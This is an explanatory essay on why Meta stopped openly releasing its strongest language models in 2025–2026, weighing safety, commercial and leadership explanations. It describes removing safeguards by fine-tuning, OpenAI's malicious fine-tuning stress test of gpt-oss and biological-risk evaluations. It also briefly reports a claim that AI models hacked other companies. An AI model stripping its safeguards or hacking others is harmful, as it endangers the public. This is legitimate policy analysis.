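# Meta's 2025 retreat from releasing its most capable AI models openly

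## Open weights and the course of events at Meta, 2023 to 2026

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the largest developers of artificial intelligence. From 2023 to early 2025 it published its best language models, the Llama family, as files that outsiders could download and run on their own machines. Other big American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, kept their best models on their own servers and sold access to them. In July 2025 Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing its files. It published some models again in August and October 2026, but those were smaller or older than its best.

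People disagree about why Meta stopped releasing its most capable models openly, partly because three events within a few months of 2025 could each explain it. A flagship model flopped, Zuckerberg put new people in charge of AI, and the company began writing about superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically everything) and its possible dangers.

### What weights are, and what holding them allows

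A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, first until the model predicts text well and then until it performs tasks well. The finished numbers are called weights, and they contain nearly everything the model has learned. To produce an answer, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. The software that does this is fairly short and much of it is public, so anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can run the model.

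*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, about 42 billion of which are used at each step. At one byte per weight, the model needs 816 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has, though Meta ran it on two linked Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, often under a licence with conditions. A closed model is available only through the developer's own products or a paid API, which lets other companies' software send it requests and receive answers. At first, Muse Spark was available only in Meta's app, on its website and, for selected partners, through a private preview of its API. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, judged that this made it even more proprietary than the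 paid models of Meta's rivals.

A third term, "open source", is contested. Meta usually applies it to its open-weight releases, and reporters often treat the two terms as interchangeable. For example, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) uses "open-weight" in the headline and "open-source" in the first sentence for the same models. Llama never met the stricter 2024 definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for ordinary software. The AI definition requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on terms that let anyone use the result for any purpose.

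The practical difference between open and closed models is who controls them after release. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can read requests, refuse them, filter answers, suspend accounts, raise the price or retire the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without Meta seeing what it does, and can keep using the same version for as long as they have working hardware.

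Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on their own material. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools for two kinds of fine-tuning, one that trains on worked examples and one that rewards the model for good results. A hospital might use such tools to teach a model the hospital's record-keeping, but someone else might use them to train away the model's refusals to help with a weapon. The filters and account monitoring that a developer runs around a closed model (system-level safeguards) can't prevent this, because they run on the developer's servers.

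Companies that download a model's weights can also sell access to the model. Seven hosting companies offered Muse Spark Open to customers on the day Meta released it. Unless the licence prevents such sales, a developer that publishes its weights may therefore have to compete on price with other sellers of its own model.

A company cannot take back model weights once it has released them, because anyone who has downloaded the files can copy them. Meta can delete its own download page and pursue people who break the licence, if it can find them, but it cannot stop the copies from running. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the first Llama with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a public message board, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to remove them. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can change or withdraw the model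 for every user at once. It can also still choose to publish the weights later, whereas a company that releases them makes a permanent decision without knowing what misuses people will discover.

### Llama, and the people who mattered

Meta gave the first Llama, in February 2023, only to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. It let most people download the weights of Llama 2 (July 2023), Llama 3 (2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) and build products on them for free. The later licences still banned a list of uses and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, which affected hardly any companies except Meta's largest competitors.

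Through these years Meta practised what can be called default openness, releasing the weights of its best model unless it had a specific reason not to. Apart from Zuckerberg, the best-known advocate of this approach inside the company was Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He founded Meta's research laboratory in 2013 and served as the company's chief AI scientist, though other managers ran the teams that built the later Llama models. He left at the end of 2025 to start a company.

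By then, authority over Meta's models had moved to a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). In June 2025, as Kahn recounts, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's cofounder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of MSL, and he and Zuckerberg recruited researchers from rival companies, reportedly with pay packages that ran into the hundreds of millions of dollars. All the Muse models come from MSL.

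Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so no outside investor could have forced the company to open or close a model against his wishes. He did not announce until August 2026 that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them.

### Timeline

- 5 April 2025: Meta released Llama 4 with open weights, to a poor reception.
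- 30 June 2025: Zuckerberg announced the formation of MSL to Meta's staff, with Wang at its head.
- 14 July 2025: The New York Times reported that senior members of MSL, Wang among them, had discussed dropping Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta had announced but not released, and developing a closed model instead.
- 30 July 2025: Zuckerberg published a short memo, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which promised to share the benefits of superintelligence widely but to be "careful about what we choose to open source".
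- 8 April 2026: Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Zuckerberg wrote the same day that the Muse family would include open models in future, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).
- 10 August 2026: Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model light enough for a personal computer, under what Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, described as a "permissive" licence. Zuckerberg published a long essay alongside it, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, and the company promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2.
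- 2 September 2026: Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, its strongest model up to then, and had not decided whether to publish the weights, as Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported.
- 12 October 2026: Meta launched a stronger series still, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents as available through the company's API and its coding product.
- 15 October 2026: Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open, with limits on commercial use.
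- 9 November 2026: Meta launched its smallest model, which Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) compares on cost with the cheaper closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI.

The retreat of 2025 consisted of a press report and one sentence in a memo. Eight months later, Meta launched a model that showed what the sentence meant in practice. Muse Glimmer came sixteen months after Llama 4. By the time Muse Spark Open came out, Meta had already launched version 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Since Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, Muse Wonder's weights cannot have been public that day. This is tiered release, in which a developer keeps its strongest model closed and publishes smaller, older or altered ones.

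### Four explanations

Meta's own explanation is that nothing fundamental changed, because the company had never promised to release every model and had always meant to decide case by case. A second explanation is that Meta's models were becoming, or would soon become, so capable that giving strangers permanent and unsupervised control of them would be reckless. A third is that Meta was spending too much on AI to keep giving the results to competitors, and wanted a product of its own to sell or build into its apps. A fourth is that the failure of Llama 4 discredited the old strategy and the old team, and led Meta to bring in leaders who had no attachment to either.

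More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations, starting with the date of the decision. If Llama 4's failure drove the change, Meta should have decided in the spring or summer of 2025, when it was replacing the people in charge. A commercial motive fits that date as well, or almost any other. A safety motive is harder to date. If Meta measured the danger in Muse Spark, it must have decided after testing that model. A safety decision in July 2025 could only have rested on a forecast about models that did not yet exist. Meta's own account doesn't imply any particular date.

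They also disagree about whether Meta's rules required it to keep the weights closed. Since early 2025, Meta has had a published framework on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The framework sets a High risk threshold, the level at which deploying a model without safeguards could substantially contribute to a catastrophic outcome. Under it, Meta judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place, for a particular way of deploying the model. Safety alone would explain the closed launch if Muse Spark was acceptable behind Meta's filters but not as a download. If it was acceptable either way, Meta must have had another reason for keeping it closed. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), does not settle the question, because it places the model within safe margins "given its deployment context", which was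 closed.

Meta's return to open weights in August 2026 is consistent with several explanations of the retreat. Zuckerberg said Meta was resuming because MSL was now "up and running", which sounds like the end of a rebuilding period and fits the explanation from Llama 4's failure. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release, as one would expect if safety had been the obstacle. It also attached commercial limits and chose a version it had already surpassed, as one would expect of a company protecting its business. A company that had always decided case by case might have done all of this too. Evidence of whether Meta withholds the models that its own tests show to be dangerous, or simply the newest and most valuable ones, could separate the explanations.

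## Meta's account that its openness was always conditional

The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta's new lab had discussed developing a closed model. A company spokesperson replied, "Our position on open source AI is unchanged." The spokesperson said Meta planned to keep releasing leading open models, but had never released everything and expected to train "a mix of open and closed models going forward". The technology writer M.G. Siegler printed the full statement in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward* (2025) and called it "bullshit".

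Meta's case can be defended, though. From 2023 onwards, Zuckerberg told interviewers that he might hold some models back and described when he would. Meta had already held back at least one. On this view, Muse Spark was the first flagship to meet a condition Meta had announced long before, and the people who felt let down in 2025 had wrongly taken Meta's habit of releasing models openly as a promise to continue.

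### Reservations in 2023 and early 2024

Zuckerberg stated the superintelligence condition two years before the memo. In June 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the balance strongly favoured openness at "the stage we are in right now", as Analytics India Magazine reported. He said companies that believed they were getting close to superintelligence should think it through a lot more. He had not yet committed to releasing Llama 2 openly, but said the discussion inside Meta was mainly about how to release it, according to The Decoder. Meta released it in July.

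That June, Meta also dropped a plan to release an open version of Voicebox, which reproduces human voices, because it feared that people would use it to deceive, according to GPB's *Meta president of global affairs Nick Clegg expresses confidence* (2023). This decision is the best evidence for the spokesperson's remark that Meta had not released everything. Digital Watch's *Meta's FAIR division defends open approach to AI models despite criticism* (2023) reports that Joelle Pineau, who then ran Meta's AI research, also said that year that the company decided how much to release based partly on how safe the code would be in outsiders' hands.

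In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced on Instagram that Meta would build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". VentureBeat left out the qualifier when it began its report by saying that Meta was developing open source artificial general intelligence. In an interview with The Verge the same day, quoted in Beebom's *Meta is Working to Achieve AGI* (2024), Zuckerberg said that Meta would generally lean towards openness while that remained sensible, safe and responsible. These conditions allowed Meta to stop releasing models openly if it judged that doing so was unsafe or no longer in its interest.

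Zuckerberg was less charitable about other companies' caution. He told The Verge that the developers with the largest leads were also calling loudest for guardrails, and that while some were surely sincere, "it's a hell of a thing how much it lines up with the strategy" (Blue Mountain Eagle, *Mark Zuckerberg aims to compete with ChatGPT with latest move*, 2024). Eighteen months later, critics could raise the same suspicion about Meta.

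### The interview of April 2024

Zuckerberg gave the most detailed account of the conditions in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), published the day Meta released the first Llama 3 models. He raised the subject himself, saying, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He expected openness to be good for outsiders and for Meta, but said Meta would not release a model if there were some "qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

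When Patel asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg would not name a specific behaviour. He said that any product can do harm, that this is acceptable as long as the company can mitigate it, and that the important question was which harms Meta could not mitigate.

Patel objected that users could fine-tune an open model to remove Meta's mitigations. He imagined someone showing a future model a petri dish to find out why their smallpox sample failed to grow. Zuckerberg conceded that bad actors would try to remove the protections, but he thought it could be just as dangerous for one institution to have far stronger AI than everyone else. He compared this to software security, where someone who knew about security holes a year or two early could break into almost any system, and society copes by sharing software widely so that everyone gets the fixes. Patel asked whether biological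 weapons work like that. Zuckerberg said he was not sure that everything did, and suggested that developers could try to keep certain knowledge out of a model's training.

If applied strictly, the mitigation test would have been harder for an open model to pass than for a closed one, which keeps its system-level safeguards. Zuckerberg did not expect the test to matter soon. He guessed that fraud, violence and other familiar harms would remain the main problem for the current models, the next generation (Llama 4) and maybe the one after (which would have been Llama 5). He was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing its models "for the foreseeable future".

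Zuckerberg also made openness conditional on Meta's interests. Patel asked whether he would give away a completely safe model that had cost $10 billion. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. Outsiders might, for example, find cheaper ways to run it, which would save Meta billions. He said openness would stop making business sense if "the model ends up being more of the product itself," because a company that released it would turn its own product into a commodity. He did not think Meta was in that position.

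Patel then said he wished Meta had a written framework, as other labs do, listing concrete findings that would rule out an open release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point, said Meta was focusing on present harms, and gave no thresholds.

One exchange in the interview fits poorly with Meta's later account. Zuckerberg said that investors could not understand why Meta would open source its models, and assumed that it would eventually make them proprietary. He treated this as a failure of imagination on their part. The interview did indicate that Meta might withhold a model one day, but Zuckerberg thought people were wrong to expect it.

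### Openness as the normal case

In July 2024, Meta released the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, and Zuckerberg published a letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He wrote that Meta was committed to open source AI, and he urged developers to build on it, partly because it would be around for the long term. He also wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

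On safety, the letter argued the opposite of the 2025 memo. Zuckerberg wrote that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". He reasoned that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* (2025) quotes this passage and his answer to the worry that Meta would give away a technical lead. He had argued that AI would stay so competitive that releasing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage", and that doing so would not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta did not rely on selling access to models.

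In the letter, Zuckerberg described safety testing but did not name any result that would stop a release. He also did not repeat the reservations he had given Patel in April. The letter did not promise to publish every future model and, read strictly, contains no promise that Meta later broke. But he was asking companies to commit their products to Llama, and they would have wanted to know that Meta might close the best version once the model became valuable enough.

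In April 2025, shortly after the launch of Llama 4, Zuckerberg was still treating release as routine. "We build what we want, and then we open-source it," he said in a second interview with Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months* (2025). He also said Meta was trying to work out how an average developer could use Behemoth, the unreleased Llama 4 model, which had more than two trillion weights. His answer was distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. He said it could capture perhaps 90 or 95% of the large model's intelligence at a tenth of its size, and that in Behemoth's case this was "the whole value".

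Patel asked whether Meta could stop releasing open models now that other companies were producing good ones. Zuckerberg was wary, saying that those companies might only be dabbling in openness, whereas it was "fundamental" for Meta, and that they might return to closed models if Meta stopped pushing. As an example, he said Google's phone system Android had started open and grown steadily more closed.

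### Three statements in July 2025

The spokesperson's statement came about eleven weeks after that interview, and the memo on personal superintelligence followed about two weeks later. Only a few lines of the memo concern openness. In them, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so the company would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it released. He did not say which capabilities would be too dangerous, how Meta would test for them, or who would decide.

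That afternoon, on a call with investors transcribed in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth observed that Meta had been a huge proponent of open source AI and asked whether Zuckerberg's thinking had changed. "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," Zuckerberg answered, adding that Meta had always released some models and kept others. He said some models were becoming so large that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", and Meta had to wrestle with whether sharing them was useful or was "primarily helping competitors". He also said that developers would face a different set of safety concerns as they approached real superintelligence. He expected Meta to remain a leader in open source and to continue keeping some of its work private.

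The remark about competitors depends on the one about size. If only companies with enormous data centres can run a model, then releasing it for free mainly helps Meta's rivals. But this argument leaves out distillation, which Zuckerberg had proposed in April as the way to make a huge model useful to ordinary developers. It also leaves out the hosting companies, which sold access to Muse Spark Open from its first day, so size alone had not made that model useless to outsiders.

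| Statement | What would lead Meta to withhold weights | Who decides | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman interview, June 2023 | A developer believes it is close to superintelligence | The developer | No. Zuckerberg gave no measure of closeness |
| The Verge interview, January 2024 | Openness stops making sense, or stops being safe and responsible | Meta | No |
| Patel interview, April 2024, on danger | A qualitative change brings harms that Meta cannot mitigate | Meta, after considering what outside researchers observe | Partly. Outsiders can test released models, but not the one Meta is holding back |
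| Patel interview, April 2024, on Meta's interests | Release stops helping Meta, for example because the model has become the product | Meta | Partly. Outsiders can see whether Meta sells access, but not its internal calculations |
| Open source letter, July 2024 | None stated | Not stated | Nothing to check |
| Spokesperson, July 2025 | None stated; Meta expects "a mix" | Meta | Only that both kinds exist. Almost any mix would fit |
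| Memo, 30 July 2025 | Superintelligence raises novel safety concerns | Meta | No |
| Earnings call, 30 July 2025, on size | The model is too large for most others to use | Meta | Yes, if Meta discloses the size |
| Earnings call, 30 July 2025, on competitors | Release would mainly help competitors | Meta | Hardly. It depends on a forecast of who would use the model |

In nearly every row, Meta decides whether the condition is met. Size is the condition an outsider could check most easily, but it is also the one that fits worst with what Meta did before and afterwards. By July 2025 the company had published a framework on catastrophic risk, of roughly the kind Patel had asked for. Zuckerberg didn't mention it in the memo or in his answer to Anmuth, although it was the only document that could have given "careful" a specific meaning.

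### Old conditions, new reasons

The evidence supports Meta's account on superintelligence, because Zuckerberg raised safety concerns about it before July 2025. He told Fridman in 2023 that developers close to superintelligence should think again about openness, and he told Patel in 2024 that a qualitative change could stop a release.

It is less clear that the condition had been met. Zuckerberg opened the memo by writing that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its systems slowly improving themselves. That afternoon he gave investors the example of teams inside Meta adapting Llama 4 to build autonomous agents that helped improve Facebook's algorithm, in low volume so far. Meta had published the weights of Llama 4's two smaller models in April. If the teams had adapted one of those, the evidence that superintelligence was in sight came partly from a model anyone could download, and Zuckerberg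 did not suggest that releasing it had been a mistake. He seems to have been concerned about later models, whereas in April 2024 he had talked about judging "each release" by what the model could do.

Zuckerberg had considered whether open releases would help competitors in both the April 2024 interview and the letter, and both times he concluded that a release gave little away because rivals had comparable models. By July 2025 he was no longer sure. He may have been thinking of the models that his expensive new team had yet to build, since Llama 4 had been poorly received and a developer that has fallen behind gives away less by releasing its models.

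Size was a new reason for withholding models. Zuckerberg knew how large Behemoth was in April 2025, and he treated its size as an engineering problem, with distillation as a promising solution. He did not explain to investors in July why distillation was no longer adequate.

In the memo, Zuckerberg did not repeat his 2024 arguments that open models are safer, that large institutions can use them to check bad actors, or that outside developers improve Meta's own technology. He still objected to centralised AI, and wrote that other companies wanted superintelligence to automate all valuable work from the centre. But his remedy was a personal assistant that would reach billions of people through Meta's apps and glasses. People would gain power by using a service whose weights Meta controls, rather than by holding the model themselves, as he had proposed in 2024. He again used the argument about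 concentrated power to support open weights in his August 2026 essay, which Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) covered.

The memo is short and mostly about a product, so what he left out of it may not mean much. The earnings call is better evidence because an analyst asked him directly about open source. He could have repeated that it was safer and good for Meta, but he gave only reasons for holding models back.

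### How people read the memo at the time

Most writers who covered the memo saw a change but disagreed about its size. Engadget found the answer on the call "notably different" from the letter but noted that some releases would continue. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) called the memo a "pullback". ITdaily's *Is Meta Reversing its Stance on Open-Source AI?* (2025) reported Zuckerberg's denial of a U-turn but found it "striking" that Meta, of all companies, was now citing security as a reason to keep AI closed.

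A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the change a "critical pivot" and admired how Meta presented it. The columnist thought the talk of personal superintelligence helped Meta through a change of strategy that might otherwise have looked like an embarrassing admission that its first approach was failing. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) said only that Meta could end up downplaying its earlier strategy. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta's AI superintelligence breakthrough* (2025) said that Meta would no longer release its most advanced models, which Zuckerberg had not written. That claim was a guess in July 2025, though it turned out to be a fair description of the next year.

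Nolan came closest to Meta's own reading. She described the memo as a shift, but pointed out that Zuckerberg had left himself "wiggle room" by saying on a podcast the year before that a significant change in capabilities might make release unsafe. She defended his consistency on that one condition, but did not go as far as the spokesperson, who claimed that nothing had changed.

Siegler, writing before the memo appeared, rejected the claim that Meta's position had not changed, but thought that closing the best models might be the right move. He expected Meta to follow Anthropic, Google and OpenAI toward keeping the newest models closed and releasing some older and smaller ones openly. That is close to what Meta did in 2026.

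### What had changed

Meta's claim that its openness was always conditional is literally true. Zuckerberg said so publicly before anyone had reason to suspect he was preparing an excuse, and Meta sometimes acted accordingly, as it did with Voicebox.

Yet "we haven't released everything" doesn't distinguish between models, and people's expectations rested on the flagships. Meta kept back Voicebox, a speech system from its researchers, while publishing its flagship Llama models. Keeping back the flagship while publishing side projects is a different policy, even though a spokesperson could truthfully call either one a mix.

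Meta's default had also changed. In April 2024 it would release a model unless it found a reason not to, and Zuckerberg expected no such reason for a generation or two. After July 2025 it would be careful about which models it released, so a release now needed a decision in its favour. The spokesperson's statement shows a milder form of the same change, since it mentions closed models as an ordinary part of the plan and gives no reason for closing them.

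Meta could reply that its rule stayed the same while the facts changed, but the timing weakens that argument. As late as April 2025, Zuckerberg was calling openness fundamental and looking for ways to make Behemoth useful to developers. Over the next three months, Behemoth did not grow and Meta announced no dangerous new capability, though it did hire a new chief AI officer and form a new lab. Perhaps Meta's staff saw something worrying internally that Zuckerberg preferred not to describe, but the public record contains no sign of it.

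The best argument that Meta's policy did not change is probably one that Meta did not make. Zuckerberg had told Patel that Meta publishes its infrastructure and keeps its products proprietary, and that a model might one day become the product. If that had happened by 2025, closing the model followed directly from what he had said. But on this argument, Meta closed its best models because they had become too valuable to give away, which is the commercial explanation.

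The other conditions also left Meta free to withhold a model, so Zuckerberg did not break an explicit promise by doing so. But they cannot explain his timing, because they were loose enough to fit almost any decision. Meta could have cited them to keep Llama 3 closed or to release Muse Spark openly.

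## The case that safety drove the change

Zuckerberg's conditions would explain the retreat if Meta had built a model that met one of them. Wang said in May 2026 that it had, and that Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark because the model triggered the company's internal safety checks.

Plenty of people with no stake in Meta make the same general argument about open weights. It goes like this:

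1. A model that is good at biology, chemistry or programming helps people who want to do harm as well as everyone else.
2. Filters and account monitoring do not travel with downloaded weights, and whoever holds the weights can train away the model's refusals.
3. A developer cannot undo a release.
4. So above some level of capability, a careful developer keeps the weights, even if it is happy to let people use the model through its own service.

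This would still let a developer release weaker models, and perhaps strong ones that lack the dangerous knowledge. No one has settled where the level lies, and developers have no common standard for finding it.

A vaccine researcher whose virus culture has died needs the same advice as a terrorist with the same problem. Meta tested models on this kind of virology troubleshooting for its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Muse Spark scored 49.7%, well above the baseline for human experts. Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta had published a year earlier, scored 26.1%. This increase could be the "qualitative change" that Zuckerberg had told Patel might stop a release, though answering multiple-choice questions is very different from growing a virus.

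Meta protects the closed version partly by monitoring how people use it. Its assistant, Meta AI, refuses dangerous questions, and Meta also runs systems meant to deter people who keep trying and to detect worrying patterns over long periods, such as fifty questions in a row about a pathogen, any one of which may look innocent. Meta could not detect such a pattern if someone were using a downloaded copy.

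### What Wang said

Wang gave his explanation in Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), a podcast interview published on 13 May, about five weeks after the launch. The developer community SuanNi summarised his remarks in *Alexandr Wang on Meta*. He said that the checks concerned biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning a model that escapes its developer's oversight, and that decisions about open releases would depend on models passing rigorous evaluations.

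Alexandr Wang told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", above all in biology, according to telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He added that other laboratories were running into the same problem as their models grew.

Wang was in a position to know the motive, because Meta disclosed that he and its director of alignment and risk were the main decision-makers on how dangerous Muse Spark was. But he also ran the division that built the model and stood to gain from its success, so his account alone can't establish the motive.

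Safety seems to have been one of Meta's reasons before the launch, though not the only one. Two days earlier, people familiar with Meta's plans told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the company wanted to make sure open versions of its new models would not "add new levels of safety risk". They also said that Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and that Wang expected some of the largest models to stay closed. Axios interpreted the plan as a hedge, with enough openness to win over developers while Meta kept models closed where the biggest ones gave it an edge.

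Wang listed more dangers than Meta had in its safety report two weeks earlier. In that report, Meta rated only chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, and rated cybersecurity and loss of control "moderate or lower". Wang may have meant that early versions had prompted a closer look in all three areas and that two turned out to be fine, or he may have been speaking loosely. Every account includes the biological concern, and the safety explanation for Muse Spark depends mostly on it.

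### Whether safeguards can survive a release

The argument for withholding weights would be much weaker if developers could build protections that still worked after a download. It would also be weaker if a model were fairly harmless even without them. Researchers published work on both possibilities in August 2025, within weeks of Zuckerberg's memo.

OpenAI was then about to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, a process the paper calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with web access. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable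 systems to find a hidden piece of text.

The altered models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below "High" in both fields. High is the level at which OpenAI requires extra safeguards before it deploys a model. Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered models with other open-weight models, and found that gpt-oss might add to the biology capabilities already available, but only slightly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that on most of its biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model. The results helped persuade OpenAI to release the weights.

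OpenAI assumed that the safeguards in gpt-oss would fail and tested how bad that would be. A developer can use this approach to justify an open release without solving the problem of durable safeguards, but only while the model is weak enough. The same test on a stronger model could give a reason to withhold it. The test also relied on the tools of 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better tools.

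Another approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, as Zuckerberg had suggested to Patel in 2024. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with several language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The researchers then attacked the models by training them further on that kind of text. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of it, more than ten times as much as models protected only by methods applied after the main training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

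This result is encouraging for open release because it weakens the claim that every safeguard disappears once strangers have the weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. That matters a good deal for Muse Spark Open, which Meta built for coding and agentic work, where models routinely look things up. It also has more than a hundred times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a much larger model might work out some of what its training data left out. Filtering probably also helps less with cybersecurity. A developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general model, but finding security holes takes largely the same programming skill that customers want.

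A developer also has to filter the data before training. If Meta found the biological problem only once Muse Spark was in training, as Wang's account implies, filtering would have meant starting again. Withholding the weights was easier, and Meta could still release them later.

### The missing danger in the 2025 memo

Zuckerberg's July 2025 memo fits poorly with the safety explanation, because he cited "novel safety concerns" without specifying a hazard, test or threshold. A company that had found a safety reason to stop publishing its best models would normally be expected to say roughly what it was.

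A defender of Meta can answer that there was nothing to test yet because the new lab had barely started. Zuckerberg was warning developers early not to count on getting the next flagship for free, which is better than encouraging them to build on a model family and surprising them later. Releasing weights is also irreversible, so it's reasonable to act on a forecast rather than wait for evidence that may come after the weights are out.

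That only partly supports the safety explanation, because Zuckerberg's forecast was about superintelligence, while Wang's later finding concerned help with biological weapons from a model he called an "appetizer", which by SuanNi's summary still lagged in agentic programming. The biological danger wasn't new either, since Patel had raised the smallpox example with Zuckerberg fifteen months before the memo. Wang's finding could explain why Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, but it cannot explain the memo, which was written before the model existed.

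### How much one more open model adds

Even if Muse Spark could help someone make a weapon, releasing it openly would add little danger if that person could already download a model about as capable.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Meta. Meta and outside specialists wrote a set of tasks that would normally stop an attacker from making progress, and Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on them. It counted an answer as possibly useful to an attacker if the answer earned at least half the available points. Muse Spark reached that mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, and the best open model on 8. The open model did slightly better on biological tasks, with 9 of 16 to Muse Spark's 8, and both reached the mark on 12 of 13 tasks covering planning and other practical matters.

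These are small numbers, and the experts disagreed about how to score the answers. Meta also used the best open model to grade every answer, including that model's own, which may have raised its score. None of the models had tools such as internet access, so the results are a lower bound on what each can do. Still, it would be hard to conclude from these scores that Muse Spark's weights would have given attackers something wholly new in biology.

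One reply is that developers can reason this way forever. If each company may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last one published, open models can become very dangerous without any single release looking reckless. Some company has to decline, and another company's carelessness is a poor reason to follow it. A company that takes this view will use a fixed risk threshold regardless of what others have released.

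Meta's sources described a different standard to Axios: avoiding "new" levels of risk. By that standard, what other developers have already published matters a great deal, and Meta's own comparison weakens the biological-risk case for keeping Muse Spark closed. The safety explanation is stronger if Meta instead used a fixed threshold.

### Zuckerberg's case for wide access

Zuckerberg himself made the best-known objection to withholding models in 2024, when he gave Patel the comparison with software security. He still held a version of this view in September 2026, when he said in an interview that he was "much more worried" about a few laboratories controlling something so capable. He complained that some of them were training more advanced models and "not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous" (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite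 dangerous’*).

The comparison with software works best for software itself, because a company can send a security fix to millions of computers within days, while nobody can distribute a new vaccine that quickly. Defenders can also use a strong model without holding its weights, and Meta raised the possibility of giving vetted researchers special access to the abilities it blocks for everyone else. Zuckerberg's complaint in 2026 was about models that nobody outside the laboratory can use at all. Launching Muse Spark in an app answers that complaint, even without releasing the weights.

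But for people who defend computer systems, access through an app can be a poor substitute for having the weights, because the safeguards that justify a closed release also block harmless work. In Meta's tests, the faster mode of Meta AI refused 30.3% of harmless cybersecurity requests, while the underlying model refused 11%. A security engineer with the weights would have run into far fewer refusals and could have trained away the rest.

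Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that Zuckerberg's position is not cautious enough. Responding to the August 2026 essay, he pointed to incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Fortune (2026) reported that he wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. If Aguirre is right, keeping the weights private is not nearly enough, because it limits what strangers can do with a model but does much less to limit what the model might do while its developer is running it.

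### What should be true if safety was the reason

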